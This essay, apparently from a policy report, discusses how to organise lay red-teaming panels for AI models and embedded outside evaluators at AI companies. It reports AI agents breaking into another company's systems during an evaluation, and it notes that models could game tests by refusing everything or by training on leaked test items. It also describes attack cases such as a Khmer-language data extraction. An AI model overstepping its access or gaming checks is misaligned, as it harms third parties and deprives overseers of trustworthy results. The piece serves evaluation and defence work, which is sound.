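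A small panel can look productive even when it misses most of the flaws. Suppose a product has 20 unrelated flaws, and each tester has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given one. A panel of 24 testers has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one flaw, but on average it finds only about four. Organisers can therefore report a success after nearly every event, but they learn very little from it about how many flaws remain.

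When testers share ideas, the effective number of testers falls. Suppose the 300 testers belong to 30 online groups of ten, and everyone in a group tries the same things. The organiser then has the equivalent of 30 independent testers, and the chance of finding the one-in-a-hundred flaw falls from 95 to 26 per cent. Members of real groups also have ideas of their own, so the true chance would be between these two figures.

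A handout of known attacks may have a similar effect, because it gives everyone the same starting point. An organiser could instead recruit through unconnected channels, give no examples and have people work alone at first. They could then share their findings in a second stage, since some attacks need several people's ideas. Separating the stages would also let the organiser measure how much the sharing added.

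### Whom to invite

Adding testers does not help if none of them has the knowledge needed to find a flaw. In the 2026 Singapore challenge, a participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to get protected data out of one app in English, but a simple question in Khmer worked at once. Three hundred testers who spoke only English would probably have missed this weakness. The example covers only one participant and one app, but it suggests that organisers should recruit people who use a product in different languages and circumstances.

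An organiser could invite people who use the system in daily life, such as the customers of a bank that uses a chatbot or blind people who have a model describe their surroundings. They know what they normally ask for and which mistakes would hurt them, which someone who has only read the product's specification may not know.

The evidence for inviting performers and pranksters is weaker. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees had done improvised comedy and treated attacks as a kind of performance, but a single interviewee is little evidence. An organiser could test the idea by recruiting equal numbers of performers and randomly chosen adults, giving them the same task, and counting the flaws each group found that the other missed.

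Teenagers have been persistent in trying to get round age checks, and they use chatbots for purposes that adults may not think of. They should take part only in panels with their parents' consent, an adult present, no sexual or violent material, and the right to stop at any time. Researchers can recruit children through schools, as Nansen and colleagues did with 12-year-olds for focus groups about getting round software. No published programme appears to have used a supervised panel of teenagers to test a frontier model.

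Adults can also find the work distressing. Nibbler's organisers encouraged participants to choose which kinds of harm to investigate and gave them information about support. They hired 14 trained raters to check the pictures because they thought it unethical to require participants to do this. These measures limit testers' exposure, but testers still have to see an unsafe picture to report it.

Testers face legal risks as well. The terms of many online services forbid attempts to get round their safeguards, and entering a computer system without permission can be a crime. Lay testers are less likely than security researchers to know the limits. The owner should therefore give written permission that names the system and the allowed methods, and promise not to sue testers who stay within those terms or close their accounts. Using a separate copy of the product, with invented customer data,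 would protect other people if a tester went too far by mistake.

### Setting a task and paying for it

Feffer and colleagues describe a trade-off in how much to tell testers. Specific instructions steer them towards problems the organiser already has in mind, while vague ones can produce findings with little relevance to real use. The Marines' game avoided much of this by setting a goal and leaving the method open. For a shopping agent, the goal might be to make it buy something its owner did not approve, which anyone can verify from the receipts.

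A fixed outcome still excludes harms the organiser has not thought of. The organiser could add a second, open track for testers to report anything that would have misled or harmed them as ordinary users. These reports would take longer to judge, and many would be trivial.

In some fields, only an expert can judge whether an answer is harmful. A lay tester who gets a model to discuss a dangerous virus, for example, cannot tell useful instructions from nonsense, and should not have to handle them. The organiser can instead hide a harmless secret behind the same safeguard, much as the DEF CON and Singapore challenges used a fake card number or a hidden text. Experts can then check in private whether the approach that revealed the secret also works on the dangerous material. It may fail there, because developers often train models specifically to refuse requests for such material.

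Prizes mostly motivate people who already expect to win. At DEF CON in 2023, the top three each won a graphics processor worth $4,500. Paying for each success would bring in more entries, but it could worsen a problem that Feffer and colleagues found, in which testers with little time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce.

A flat hourly rate with a bonus for new finds would avoid some of this, and would let people who cannot afford to work unpaid take part. At $25 an hour, 300 testers working eight hours each would cost $60,000, about a third of what Gray Swan (2025) paid in prizes in its month-long spring contest.

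Judging submissions also takes a lot of time. Five raters checked each Nibbler submission, and each rater took about five minutes, so rating all 1,518 submissions took more than 630 hours.

### Rewarding new ideas and using duplicates

Five raters judged each Nibbler submission, which earned 0.2 points for each rater who considered the request safe and the picture unsafe. The organisers multiplied each participant's total by a creativity score, which rose with the variety of that person's requests and the resulting failures. This rewards people for not repeating themselves, but two people can still score well with the same ideas.

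In the Singapore challenge, the points for a task depended on how often people solved it. An organiser could apply this to individual flaws by dividing a fixed number of points among everyone who reports the same one. If a flaw is worth 100 points, 50 people who report it get two each, while a sole finder gets all 100. This gives testers a reason to look where others don't and to keep their ideas to themselves until the end, which also makes them more independent.

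The organiser should score severity separately from novelty, so that a low novelty score does not delay a repair. If 50 people find the same flaw in an afternoon, customers will probably meet it too, while a flaw that only one person finds may be an oddity.

Reports of bias are harder to score because people disagree about what counts. Nibbler participants marked 407 pictures as showing stereotypes or bias. At least one of the five raters agreed in 150 cases, and a majority agreed in only three. Quaye and colleagues suggest that such judgements depend heavily on personal background. If so, judges from outside the group concerned could reject valid reports. Adding judges from that group would help, though some of the reports may have been wrong.

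An organiser should merge duplicate reports but keep a count of them. If two separate panels test the same product, the overlap between their finds can be used to estimate how many flaws exist. Biologists use this method to count animals. Suppose one panel finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second panel has found 12 of the first panel's 40, or 30 per cent. If its 30 finds are also 30 per cent of all the flaws, there are about 100 in total. The panels have found 58 different flaws between them, so about 42 are still to be found.

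The estimate is usually too low, because easy flaws turn up on both lists while hard ones turn up on neither. Shared ideas also lower it by increasing the overlap. The organiser can therefore treat the result as a rough minimum.

### From a find to a repeatable test

A single bad reply is a weak basis for a repair, because the same model can answer the same question differently the next time. In Singapore, an app leaked its data on one attempt but not on another. If a fault appears in 5 per cent of attempts, a developer needs 59 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Two or three failed attempts to reproduce a fault therefore don't justify rejecting the report.

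The organiser's staff should first repeat a tester's attack many times and record how often it works. They can then remove parts of it until they know which ones matter, write variations with different wording and settings, and define exactly what counts as a failure. They also need harmless requests that resemble the attack, because otherwise a model could pass by refusing everything. The result is a small evaluation that the developer can run on every new version. The DEF CON participants had to do this work themselves in 2024, but it takes technical skill, so lay testers should not have to.

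If the developer sees every variation, it can train the model on them and pass the test without fixing the underlying weakness. Keeping some variations secret makes this harder.

Testers and developers may also disagree about whether a finding is a flaw. In 2024, OLMo's developers accepted or rejected each report, and independent experts helped to settle disputes. Involving independent experts is better than leaving the decision to developers alone, because developers have an interest in keeping the list of flaws short.

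Published findings can help attackers. Feffer and colleagues found that only half of the six exercises they studied had released specific examples, although one had published all 38,961 attacks for others to use in testing. An organiser could immediately announce the kind of flaw and how many people found it, then release the exact wording after the developer repairs the flaw or a fixed deadline passes. Without the deadline, a developer could keep a serious flaw hidden indefinitely by never repairing it.

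### The charge of security theatre

Companies can also use red-teaming to reassure people without changing anything. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting it as an answer to every possible risk verges on "security theater". All six exercises they examined found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Companies published few details of their fixes, so it was often hard to tell whether they had dealt with the problems.

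The criticism is fair, but it applies more to companies' claims than to the tests. In each of the six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Release may also have been reasonable if the company fixed the faults first. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who do this work at Microsoft, say some scepticism about its effectiveness is healthy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds that current practice focuses too narrowly on technical weaknesses in models, and inviting more people to attack the same models would not change that.

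Feffer and colleagues list questions for organisers, including which version of the model people will test, how much risk is acceptable and who is responsible for repairs. Answering these publicly before the test would make it harder to run the exercise just for show. A developer could state, for example, that it will delay the release if testers can make an agent spend money without approval in more than 1 per cent of attempts. The developer should also report what nobody tested, because the public might otherwise assume the exercise covered everything.

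### Experts inside the companies

A lay panel normally sees only a finished product. Apollo Research, which tests models for hidden misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing at that stage is too late for some risks. It cites the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. The problem arose well before the model's final version, so testing that version could not have caught it.

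Anthropic has responded by letting outside experts work inside the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings from their reports.

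Anthropic looks for evaluators who are almost the opposite of the lay testers an organiser wants. They must know how to assess frontier models and how such assessments can go wrong, and they must be independent, so they cannot own shares in the company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of how far the power to redact can reach. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what was missing, so readers know roughly what they cannot see but have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

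OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. At least two of the projects are short and have a defined scope. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the measures that control them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

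The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they provide less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged, which was access equal to an employee's (Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by early December Apollo was saying OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. Apollo could say so because it had negotiated the right to explain its working conditions in public. This is an improvement on June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for the text it published.

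Anthropic gives METR wider access than OpenAI gives Apollo, but redactions limit what the public can learn from the arrangement. Both companies are still experimenting. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

Lay panels could ask for the same right to describe their working conditions, including what the developer would not let them test. Embedded experts could also follow up the panels' findings, since a lay tester can check only whether an old trick still works after a repair. The experts could look at the training data to find out whether the developer had fixed the general weakness or only trained the model on the examples the panel reported.
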